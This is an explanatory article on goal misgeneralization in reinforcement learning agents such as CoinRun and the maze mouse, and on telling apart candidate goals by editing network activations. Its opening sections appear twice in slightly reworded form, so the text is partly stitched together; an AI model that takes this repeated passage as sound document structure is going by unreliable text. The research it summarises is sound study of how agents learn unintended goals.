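# Diagnosing which goal an agent pursues by editing its internal representations

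## Two goals that training rewards equally

An artificial agent that learns by trial and error can learn to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, and its behavior during training may not reveal this. This happens when two features of the training environment always occur together. If the coin in a video game is always at the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end of the level will play the same way and get the same score. One way to tell them apart is to find the numbers in the agent's neural network that encode one of the two features, change them while the network is running, and see what the agent does. Researchers developed this method between 2020 and 2023, largely on two simple games.

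These agents are trained by reinforcement learning. The designers choose a reward rather than writing instructions. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its possible actions. Here, a neural network computes the policy. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers each layer computes while processing an observation, so they change with every new observation.

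Many of the layers are convolutional, meaning they pass the same small filters over every part of the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. Positions in the grid roughly match positions in the image, so a large number in the upper left of a channel is a response to something in the upper left of the image. The networks also have a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. The training algorithm uses that estimate to improve the policy, but the critic doesn't choose actions.

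Features are confounded if they always occur together in training. An agent's candidate goals are the goals that would each explain what it did in training.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode (one playthrough of a level). CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style environments in which a program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn to play rather than memorize a few routes.

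Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin always sat at the far right end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million timesteps of training on 100,000 generated levels, the agents reliably reached the end. The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable spot in each level and let the agents play without further training. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles well.

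Counting such failures is complicated because a policy that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and used this as the baseline for complete misgeneralization. Even their agent trained with the coin always at the end missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so it may have had a slight preference for the coin, too weak to change what it usually did.

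They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. On the training levels, they counted how often each agent died or got stuck, which are failures of capability. On levels with the coin placed at random, they counted how often the agent missed the coin but still reached the end. Randomizing just 2% of the training levels made this second kind of failure much rarer, and randomizing more reduced it further.

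*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a different network, one with a memory of earlier frames. The team trained ten agents from different random starting points, tested each on 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results. The agents trained with the coin at the end again ran past a coin in the middle of the level, so the original result is unlikely to have been a quirk of one algorithm or one training run. The accompanying web page, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, has videos in which such an agent dodges monsters, reaches the end, and stays in the level until time runs out, with a reward of zero.

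They also varied the coin's position differently, spreading it evenly over a stretch of the level that ended at the right edge and making the stretch longer from one agent to the next. A stretch covering the rightmost 20% was enough to train an agent that went for the coin wherever it was at test time. They describe sampling positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so that agent seems to have seen the coin in as few as three horizontal positions during training.

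The two groups' results differ on one point. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the agent trained with the coin at the end scored almost the same as when the coin was visible, which suggests that it touched coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues found an agent that touched coins slightly more often than it would have by accident. The difference is small and the agents were not the same, but we can't tell from scores alone whether a CoinRun agent's network registers the coin at all.

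### Cheese in the corner

The other game is a maze, with the agent drawn as a mouse. In the standard Procgen version, the cheese is at a random spot and the mouse is rewarded for reaching it. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, following an idea Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020. When they later placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and navigated to the upper right corner.

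Here, too, they varied the training, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze and training a separate agent for each region size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers had not expected this, since by then heading for the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the reward. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined fifteen of these agents, with regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They report that the two agents with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares at all.

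The maze agents needed much more variety than the CoinRun agents did, and the reason is unclear. When all the cheese is near the corner, the corner is still an excellent first guess, but this doesn't explain the gap. The end of a CoinRun level is also an excellent first guess when the coins are all in the last fifth, and there the agents learned to go for the coin. Neither group of researchers compared the two games under matched conditions.

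A third game from the same paper has features that go together only loosely. In Keys and Chests the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the scarce thing and collecting them was a good policy. At test time Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio. The agent then went out of its way to pick up all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them could never be of use. Sometimes it even got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen. (In a further maze experiment the confounded features were the color and the shape of the target.)

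Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold for failures like these to occur. Training has to be varied enough to give the agent skills that survive a change of environment. There also has to be a proxy, a stand-in for the real goal, that coincides with the reward in training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but meeting them does not guarantee the failure. Which goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm. The researchers expect proxies to have an advantage when they involve simpler features, as with "keep going right", or when the agent encounters them more often than the reward, as with the keys.

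### Losing the goal without losing the skill

All of these games show goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent can also fail by losing its competence, so that it no longer does anything sensible. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D environment that can fail in both ways. The agent has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. If they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent follows it skillfully around the obstacles and accumulates penalties, even though it observes its rewards. Its skill leaves it with a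 worse score than random behavior, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

The distinction needs a sharper form if anyone is to measure it. In Langosco and colleagues' version, designers train a policy on a reward R, the intended objective. In the changed environment the policy collects little of R, because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize another reward R′, its behavioral objective. To pin down "capably" they use a framework that Laurent Orseau and others published in 2018, which weighs two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path that the policy takes through the environment. On one explanation the policy is an agent with some reward function:

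$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\rm agt}(R)$$

Here η_agt(R) is the weight given in advance to each possible reward function, and the other factor is the probability that an agent with that reward would produce the path. On the rival explanation the policy is a mere device, a rule d that reacts to what it meets and aims at nothing:

$$p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

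A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over the paths it takes there.

They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid, where each possible reward function makes one square the goal. For a policy that walks to the old goal square after the goal has moved, the negative logarithm of the probability (lower means more likely) was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which gives a probability of 0.9999 that the policy is an agent. For a policy that wanders at random unless it stumbles on a route it knows, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability fell to 0.0674. A policy that reliably finds the goal also scores 0.9999, so telling success from misgeneralization requires the reward as well. I would not rely heavily on this test, and its inventors do not either.

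## Two goals that training rewards equally

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn a goal its designers did not intend, and its behavior during training may not reveal this. The problem arises when two features of the training environment always occur together. If the coin in a video game always lies at the end of the level, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level will play the same way and get the same score. One way to tell them apart is to find the numbers in the agent's neural network that encode one of the two features, change them while the network is running, and see what the agent does. Researchers developed this method largely on two simple games, in work from 2020 to 2023.

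The agents described here are trained by reinforcement learning. Their designers choose a reward rather than write instructions. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its possible actions. Here a neural network computes the policy. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. The network's activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, as it processes an observation, so they change with each new observation.

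Many of the layers are convolutional, so they pass the same small filters over every part of the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, whose positions roughly match positions in the image. A large activation in the upper left of a channel is a response to something in the upper left of the image. The networks also have a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. The training algorithm uses that estimate to improve the policy, but the critic does not choose actions.

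Features are confounded when they always occur together in training. An agent's candidate goals are the goals that would each explain what it did in training.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left edge of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward, 10, when it touches the coin. Touching the coin also ends the episode, which is one playthrough of a level. The game belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style environments in which a program generates the levels, so the agent has to learn to play instead of memorizing a few routes.

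Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin always sat at the far right end, next to a wall. After 200 million timesteps of training on 100,000 generated levels, the agents reliably reached the end. The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable spot in each level and let the agents play without further training. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still handling obstacles well.

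A policy that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and used this as the baseline for complete misgeneralization. Even their agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than a policy that ignored the coin would. So the agent may have had a slight tendency to go toward the coin, too weak to change its usual behavior.

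They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. On the training levels they counted capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck. On levels with a randomly placed coin, they counted how often the agent misses the coin but still reaches the end. With a random coin in just 2% of the training levels, agents ran past the coin far less often, and more randomization reduced this further.

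In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a different network, which had a memory of earlier frames. They averaged over ten training runs from different random starting points and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. The agents trained with the coin at the end of the level again ran past a coin in the middle, so the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. The group also posted videos on a web page with the same title as the paper. They show such an agent dodging monsters, running to the end, and playing on until time runs out, with a reward of zero.

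They also varied the coin's position differently, spreading it evenly over a stretch of the level that ended at the right edge and making the stretch longer from one agent to the next. A stretch covering the rightmost 20% was enough for an agent to go for the coin wherever it was at test time. They describe sampling positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so that agent seems to have seen the coin in as few as three horizontal positions during training.

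When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the agent trained with the coin at the end of the level scored almost exactly what it had scored with the coin in view, which suggests that it touched coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues found an agent that touched the coin more often than it would have by accident. The results don't contradict each other, because the agents were different, but scores alone don't show whether a CoinRun agent's network represents the coin at all.

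### Cheese in the corner

The other game is a maze in which the agent is a mouse. In the standard Procgen version, cheese lies at a random spot and the mouse earns its reward by reaching it. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, following an idea Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020. When they later placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

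Here, too, they varied the training. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze and trained a separate agent for each region size, from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere. But agents kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because heading for the corner no longer always led to the reward. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They count fifteen agents, with regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares, and report that the two trained on the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

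The maze agents needed much more variety than the CoinRun agents did. The reason is unclear, and neither group of researchers compared the two games under matched conditions. The corner is an excellent first guess when all the cheese is near it, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the end of a CoinRun level is also an excellent first guess when the coins are in the last fifth, and those agents still learned to go for the coin.

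Another game from the same paper has features that go together only loosely. In Keys and Chests the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the scarce thing and collecting them was a good policy. At test time Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio. The agent then went out of its way to pick up all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them could never be of use. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen. (In a further maze experiment the confounded features were the color and the shape of the target.)

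The paper names two necessary conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to give the agent skills that still work in a new environment, and some proxy, a stand-in for the real goal, must correlate with the reward in training but diverge from it afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but meeting them does not guarantee the failure. Which goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm. The researchers expect proxies to have an advantage when they involve simpler features ("keep going right" is a very simple policy) or when the agent encounters them more often than the reward, as with the keys.

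### Losing the goal without losing the skill

All of these games show goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent can also fail by losing its competence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D environment that fails in both ways. It has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know at the start, and in training it learns to follow an expert bot that visits them correctly. If the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it loses competence and gets stuck near the top of the map. If they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent follows it skillfully around the obstacles and collects penalties, even though it observes its rewards. Its skill makes the outcome worse in this case, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned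 0 or 1.

The distinction needs a sharper form if anyone is to measure it. In the version that Langosco and colleagues give, designers train a policy on a reward R, the intended objective. In the changed environment the policy collects little of R, because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize another reward R′, its behavioral objective. To pin down "capably" they use a framework that Laurent Orseau and others published in 2018, which weighs two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path that the policy takes through the environment. On one explanation the policy is an agent with some reward function:

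$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\rm agt}(R)$$

Here η_agt(R) is the weight that the researchers assign in advance to each possible reward function, and the other factor is the probability that an agent with that reward would produce the path. On the rival explanation the policy is a mere device, a rule d that reacts to what it meets and aims at nothing:

$$p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

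A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, averaged over the paths it takes there, p_agt is larger than p_dev.

The researchers tested this on a 20 by 20 grid, where each possible reward function makes one square the goal. For a policy that walks to the old goal square after the goal has moved, the negative log probability (lower means more likely) was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which gives a 0.9999 probability that it is an agent. For a policy that wanders at random unless it stumbles on the one route it knows, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability was 0.0674. A policy that reliably finds the goal also scores 0.9999, so the reward is needed to tell success from misgeneralization. The researchers scripted the paths themselves, so this tests the definition more than any real agent, and they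 concede that the sums quickly become impossible to compute for large environments.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally count it as capable if it could do the task well after only a little further tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch. Otherwise, they would call this a capability failure.

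Both definitions describe only the agent's outward behavior. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a system can have a goal in their sense without representing any goal internally. The same behavior also usually fits several goals. Langosco and colleagues note that a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level might be navigating toward a tall, left-facing wall. More training levels of the same kind would not show which goal the agent pursues, which is the reason for examining the network's internals.

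### The network with the cheese in a 5 by 5 corner

Mini and colleagues ran their maze editing experiments mainly on one agent from the corner-region series. It was trained on mazes with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right 5 by 5 area. They chose this already trained agent partly because it misgeneralizes and partly because people can easily see what a policy is doing in a maze.

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its input is a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, and its output is a probability for each of five actions: moving in one of the four directions or standing still. The mazes sit on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with padding around the smaller ones, so each square, including the one with the cheese, is less than three pixels wide. The network has no memory and sees one image at a time, so an experimenter can put the mouse on any free square,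 run the network once, and read off what it would do there. Repeating this for every free square gives a complete map of the policy in that maze.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Each position in a channel corresponds to a patch of the maze roughly one and a half squares wide. The policy and the critic share the convolutional layers, so changing these activations can affect both.

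The cheese and the top-right corner were only approximately confounded in this agent's training. A mouse that walked to the corner and stopped would often have missed the cheese by a few squares, so training rewarded some attention to the cheese. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent goes to it in some mazes, goes to the top right instead in others, and reaches neither in a few. Because the mazes contain no loops, there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner overlap at first and then split at the decision square, where Mini and colleagues took several of their main measurements.

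## How editing one feature tells the candidate goals apart

Imagine an agent on a line, at position x. The coin is at position c, the end of the level is at position e, and the agent's network computes both positions from the image. It then combines them into a score:

$$s = w_c\,(c - x) + w_e\,(e - x)$$

The agent moves right if s is positive and left if s is negative. Training sets the two weights, which determine what the agent pursues. An agent with w_e = 0 is a pure coin-seeker, and one with w_c = 0 is a pure end-seeker. Real networks are more complicated, but the toy agent makes it easy to see what an edit can and can't reveal.

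In training the coin is always at the end, so c = e and the score reduces to (w_c + w_e)(e − x). Only the sum of the weights affects behavior. If the agent is at x = 5 and c = e = 10, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give a score of 5. So do the weights (2, −1), which describe an agent drawn to the coin and repelled by the end.

Next, we overwrite c with 2 while the network is running. This is a latent intervention, or latent edit, which changes activations but not the image or the weights. The coin-seeker's score drops to −3 and it turns around, while the end-seeker still scores 5. The mixed agent, with weights (0.5, 0.5), scores 1 and keeps going right, so its direction alone doesn't distinguish it from an end-seeker. If we overwrite c with −1 instead, the coin-seeker scores −6, the end-seeker 5 and the mixed agent −0.5, so the mixed agent turns around too. Telling it apart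 from both pure agents by direction therefore takes a series of edits.

Setting s to zero gives the coin position at which an agent turns:

$$c^* = x - \frac{w_e}{w_c}\,(e - x)$$

The mixed agent turns when the edited coin position drops below 0. For an agent with weights (0.9, 0.1), the threshold is about 4.4, so it turns almost as soon as the coin is behind it. For weights (0.1, 0.9), the threshold is −40, and an experimenter who stopped at −1 would conclude that the agent seeks only the end. A finite series of edits can show that the coin has little weight, but not that its weight is exactly zero.

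An edit is more informative if we can see the agent's probability of moving right, not just the direction it moves. Suppose that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Overwriting c with 2 then lowers it from 99% to 73% for the mixed agent, so a single edit shows that the coin affects its choice. The maze network also outputs probabilities, so experimenters can look for such shifts even when the most likely action stays the same.

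Another agent, the coin-blind one, never computes c, and its score is simply e − x. It behaves like the others in training and exactly like the end-seeker in the game, wherever the coin is. But we can't overwrite c with 2 in its network, because the network has no c. A related possibility is a network that computes one number for "the place with the coin and the wall", since nothing in training required separate numbers for them. Editing that number moves both features together, so the edit can't show which one the agent pursues.

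### What each edit predicts

Removing a feature, which researchers call ablation, can require setting it to a value other than zero. In the toy model, setting c to zero puts the coin at position 0, so the coin-seeker turns around with a score of −5. Setting c equal to x removes the coin's pull because the coin's term becomes zero. In a real network, too, setting a feature to zero may not remove its effect.

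Resampling replaces c with the value that the network computes on a different observation. If that observation has its coin at 2, the result is the same as writing in 2 by hand, except that the new value is one the network actually produces. If it also has its coin at 10, nothing should change. This is trivially true in the toy, but it is a useful control in a real network, because the activations identified as c may also carry information about walls or the agent, in which case swapping them changes behavior even though the coin's position is the same.

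The table gives each agent's score and direction at x = 5. Before the edit, the coin and the end are both at 10.

| Edit | Coin-seeker (1, 0) | End-seeker (0, 1) | Mixed (0.5, 0.5) | Coin-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, right | 5, right | 5, right | 5, right |
| Remove the coin | 0, no preference | 5, right | 2.5, right | nothing to edit |
| Move the coin to 2 | −3, left | 5, right | 1, right | nothing to edit |
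| Move the coin to −1 | −6, left | 5, right | −0.5, left | nothing to edit |
| Resample the coin, other coin at 10 | 5, right | 5, right | 5, right | nothing to edit |
| Resample the coin, other coin at 2 | −3, left | 5, right | 1, right | nothing to edit |
| Remove the end | 5, right | 0, no preference | 2.5, right | 0, no preference |
| Move the end to 2 | 5, right | −3, left | 1, right | −3, left |
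| Move the end to −1 | 5, right | −6, left | −0.5, left | −6, left |
| Resample the end, other end at 10 | 5, right | 5, right | 5, right | 5, right |
| Resample the end, other end at 2 | 5, right | −3, left | 1, right | −3, left |

Editing only the coin is not enough to identify an end-seeker. An end-seeker behaves the same after a coin edit, but so does any agent when the edit fails. The experimenter may have changed the wrong activations, or the network may keep a second copy of c elsewhere. Editing the end can provide positive evidence. If the agent turns around when its representation of the end moves, that supports the hypothesis that it seeks the end.

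If neither edit changes the agent's behavior, the list of candidate goals may be too short. An agent could move right with no term for the coin or the end. Langosco and colleagues tested something close to this by making the wall at the end of CoinRun levels permeable. The toy end-seeker would turn back after passing e, because e − x becomes negative. The real agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it and kept going every time, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

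### Behavior underdetermines reward

The toy agent is a small case of a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. In an early paper on the task, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a given policy is optimal under many reward functions.

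*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes a harmless kind of unidentifiability from a serious one. The harmless kind, representational unidentifiability, occurs when reward functions lead to the same behavior in every possible environment, as when one doubles all the rewards of another or adds the same constant to each. In the toy example, agents with weights (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) turn at the same places, so no edit can separate them by direction, and there is no need to separate them. The serious kind, experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two reward functions lead to the same behavior in the environments seen so far but would lead to different behavior in some other environment, as with the coin and the end of the level.

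They illustrate this with an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest path to square A. The agent may care only about A, or it may also get a little reward from square B and pass through B whenever a shortest path to A allows it. Its behavior in that maze fits both possibilities. In a second maze with different walls, the agent's path shows that B is rewarding. In a third, the agent goes to B instead when A is 11 or more steps away and B is 4 or fewer. Like moving the toy's coin farther and farther back, the third maze shows when one attraction outweighs the other.

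Formally, each experiment consists of an environment E and the policy π observed there, and it leaves a set K(E, π) of reward functions that would explain the policy. A series of experiments leaves only the reward functions that explain all of them:

$$K(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{(E,\pi)\in\mathcal{E}} K(E,\pi)$$

The same calculation works for edits. After training, w_c + w_e is positive. If the agent keeps moving right when c = 2, then −3w_c + 5w_e is positive, so w_e is more than 0.6 times w_c. If it turns left when c = −1, then −6w_c + 5w_e is negative, so w_e is less than 1.2 times w_c. Together, the two edits show that w_e/w_c is between 0.6 and 1.2. The true ratio for the mixed agent is 1.

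An experimenter who can build any environment needs few experiments to estimate an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh give a procedure whose number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed in the estimated rewards. It first finds the best and worst states. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and keeps halving the range of odds until it finds where the agent switches. They concede that nobody has this much control over an environment in practice. However, a single environment gives poor estimates. In their simulations on 10 by 10 grid mazes, where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

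Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reach a related result for agents whose objective includes a bonus for acting somewhat randomly. Even perfect knowledge of such an agent's behavior in one environment does not identify its reward, but its behavior in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors can. A discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

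Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if someone only wants to compute an optimal policy, any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough. In CoinRun, the candidate goals share optimal policies only while the coin stays at the end of the level.

More recently, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) showed how little an agent's behavior may reveal about what it will do in a new situation, even under assumptions that help the observer. The paper assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility under an internal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and doctors then want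 to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far but favor opposite treatments for the new patients.

Behavioral data narrow the range of advantages that the AI could expect from one treatment over the other, which could otherwise lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but they don't rule out either treatment. The expected advantage is at least −0.4 for the second treatment over the first, and at least −0.8 for the first over the second. Ruling out a treatment would require one of these lower bounds to be positive.

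Even these bounds assume that the observer can see the utility the AI is maximizing. If the AI may have learned a proxy, and the observer assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, both bounds fall to −1 and past behavior gives no information about the new case. If the proxy agrees at least 90% of the time when the intended measure shows a healthy patient, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to missing information about the mechanisms that produce the agent's decisions. Editing activations supplies some of that information by showing how behavior depends on one internal quantity while the rest stays fixed.

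### Why not just move the coin?

Amin and Singh's remedy is to change the environment, and the obvious way to do that in CoinRun is to move the coin. Often this is the better test. It takes little work and doesn't require finding c. It also affects the whole network, including parts that nobody has identified. Mini and colleagues could steer the mouse to a chosen square more strongly by placing real cheese there than by editing the activations they had found, which suggests that other parts of the network respond to the cheese too. Moving the coin also directly shows what most people want to know, which is what the agent will do when the coin is not at the end of the level.

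Editing the environment can separate features other than position. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes those where the line blocked the way to the gem. Its behavior alone showed that it followed color more than shape.

Researchers can also change two things at once to see whether they interact. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this in Crafter, a survival game with a symbolic state that researchers can edit precisely while the agent's weights stay frozen. If the critic merely associates diamonds with reward, its value estimate should rise whenever a diamond appears nearby. If it has learned the game's rules, the estimate should rise substantially only when the agent also has the iron pickaxe needed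 to mine the diamond.

Not every changed level is a test, however. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define when a level θ fails to distinguish a proxy goal R̃ from the true goal R:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

V is a policy's expected total reward in that level, with later rewards counting for less. In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. If the toy's coin is at 8 and the end is at 10, the features no longer coincide, but from x = 5 both pure agents go right, and the end-seeker passes over the coin on its way.

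A raw score can mislead for the same reason. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin at the end of each level, then found that it still got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. That was only slightly better than a policy that just cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right, which got the coin in 55.50%. The group watched their trained agent run past coins and keep jumping against the right-hand wall.

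A latent edit can be worth the extra trouble when nobody can build a level that separates the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train in such levels once they have identified them, but note that different assumptions may be necessary if no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals. A latent edit does not require the level to exist. For example, if the toy's level starts at position 0, a game designer cannot put the coin at −1, but an experimenter can write −1 into the network. However, a real network may never have computed such a value, and its behavior may not continue smoothly below zero as the toy's formula does.

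A second case is a feature that nobody can move, such as the top-right corner of a maze. Designers can still change which squares the mouse can reach, and Mini and colleagues did this to find the activations that depend on the corner. They altered a maze so that its open path reached higher up, and took the difference between the network's activations on the altered and original mazes. They could then add that difference to the network's activations while the mouse was in the original maze. Even here, the latent edit was derived from a change to the environment, though the final test did not need one.

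I think latent edits are best justified when the question is about the mechanism. The end-seeker and the coin-blind agent behave identically in every level and differ only in whether the network computes c, so no arrangement of coins can tell them apart. Changing the environment also tends to alter several internal quantities at once. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a robot model is instructed to pick up a banana, and the researchers try to make it reach for an apple instead. They edit the model's representation of what the target is, where it appears in the camera image, or where it is located. Physically swapping the fruit would change the last two together. They judge each edit by comparing where the predicted movement ends with where it ends when they replace the full set of activations at the same point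 in the network.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers chose levels with a short route and a long one, then added vectors to the agent's internal state to discourage the short route and encourage the long one. The vectors came from probes, small classifiers trained to read a feature from the activations. An intervention succeeded only if the agent still solved the level and took the long route. The short route stayed open, so the change of path has to come from the change in activations. Blocking the short route with a wall would also have sent the agent the long way round, but it would only have shown that the agent can find a detour.

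Where both kinds of edit are possible, we can use one to check the other. Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese's effect from the network's activations and compared the mouse's behavior with its behavior in the same maze without cheese. The two often matched, but they differed in a few mazes, so the subtraction does something besides hiding the cheese.

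## Finding where the network represents each candidate

The toy agent stores the coin's position in one labeled number, so experimenters can edit it directly. The maze network has 32,768 unlabeled activations at a single layer, so they have to find the ones that encode the cheese's position before they can edit them.

### From a contrast pair to eleven channels

Mini and colleagues started with a contrast pair, two observations that differ in one feature. They took a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, with the mouse on its starting square in both. They ran the network on each image and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The walls, the mouse and the top-right corner are the same in both images, so any difference between the activations comes from the cheese. (The same difference, added or subtracted in later runs, is a steering vector.)

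The next step is to rank the activations by how much they changed. Raw size is a poor guide, because some activations vary a lot between any two mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a July 2023 post about the same network, suggests measuring each activation's standard deviation over many random mazes and comparing the change with that. As a ratio, for activation j and observations x₁ and x₂, this is

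$$r_j = \frac{|a_j(x_1) - a_j(x_2)|}{\sigma_j}$$

A change of 3 in an activation that normally varies by 6 gives a ratio of 0.5. A change of 1 in an activation that normally varies by 0.1 gives a ratio of 10, so the second activation is the better one to investigate.

Mini and colleagues searched less formally. They had built a maze editor and a display that redrew the activations whenever someone changed the maze. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the cheese attracted the mouse slightly but reliably less, with no other visible effect.

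The team then moved the cheese around the maze and watched all 128 channels. In eleven of them (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113), the activations visibly followed the cheese. This is a stricter test than comparing activations with and without cheese, because a channel that only responds to the presence of cheese somewhere in the maze would pass that comparison, but its pattern would not move with the cheese.

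As a further check, they resampled these eleven channels from another maze. At decision squares in 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action 40% of the time when the other maze had cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels also carry a little information besides the cheese's position.

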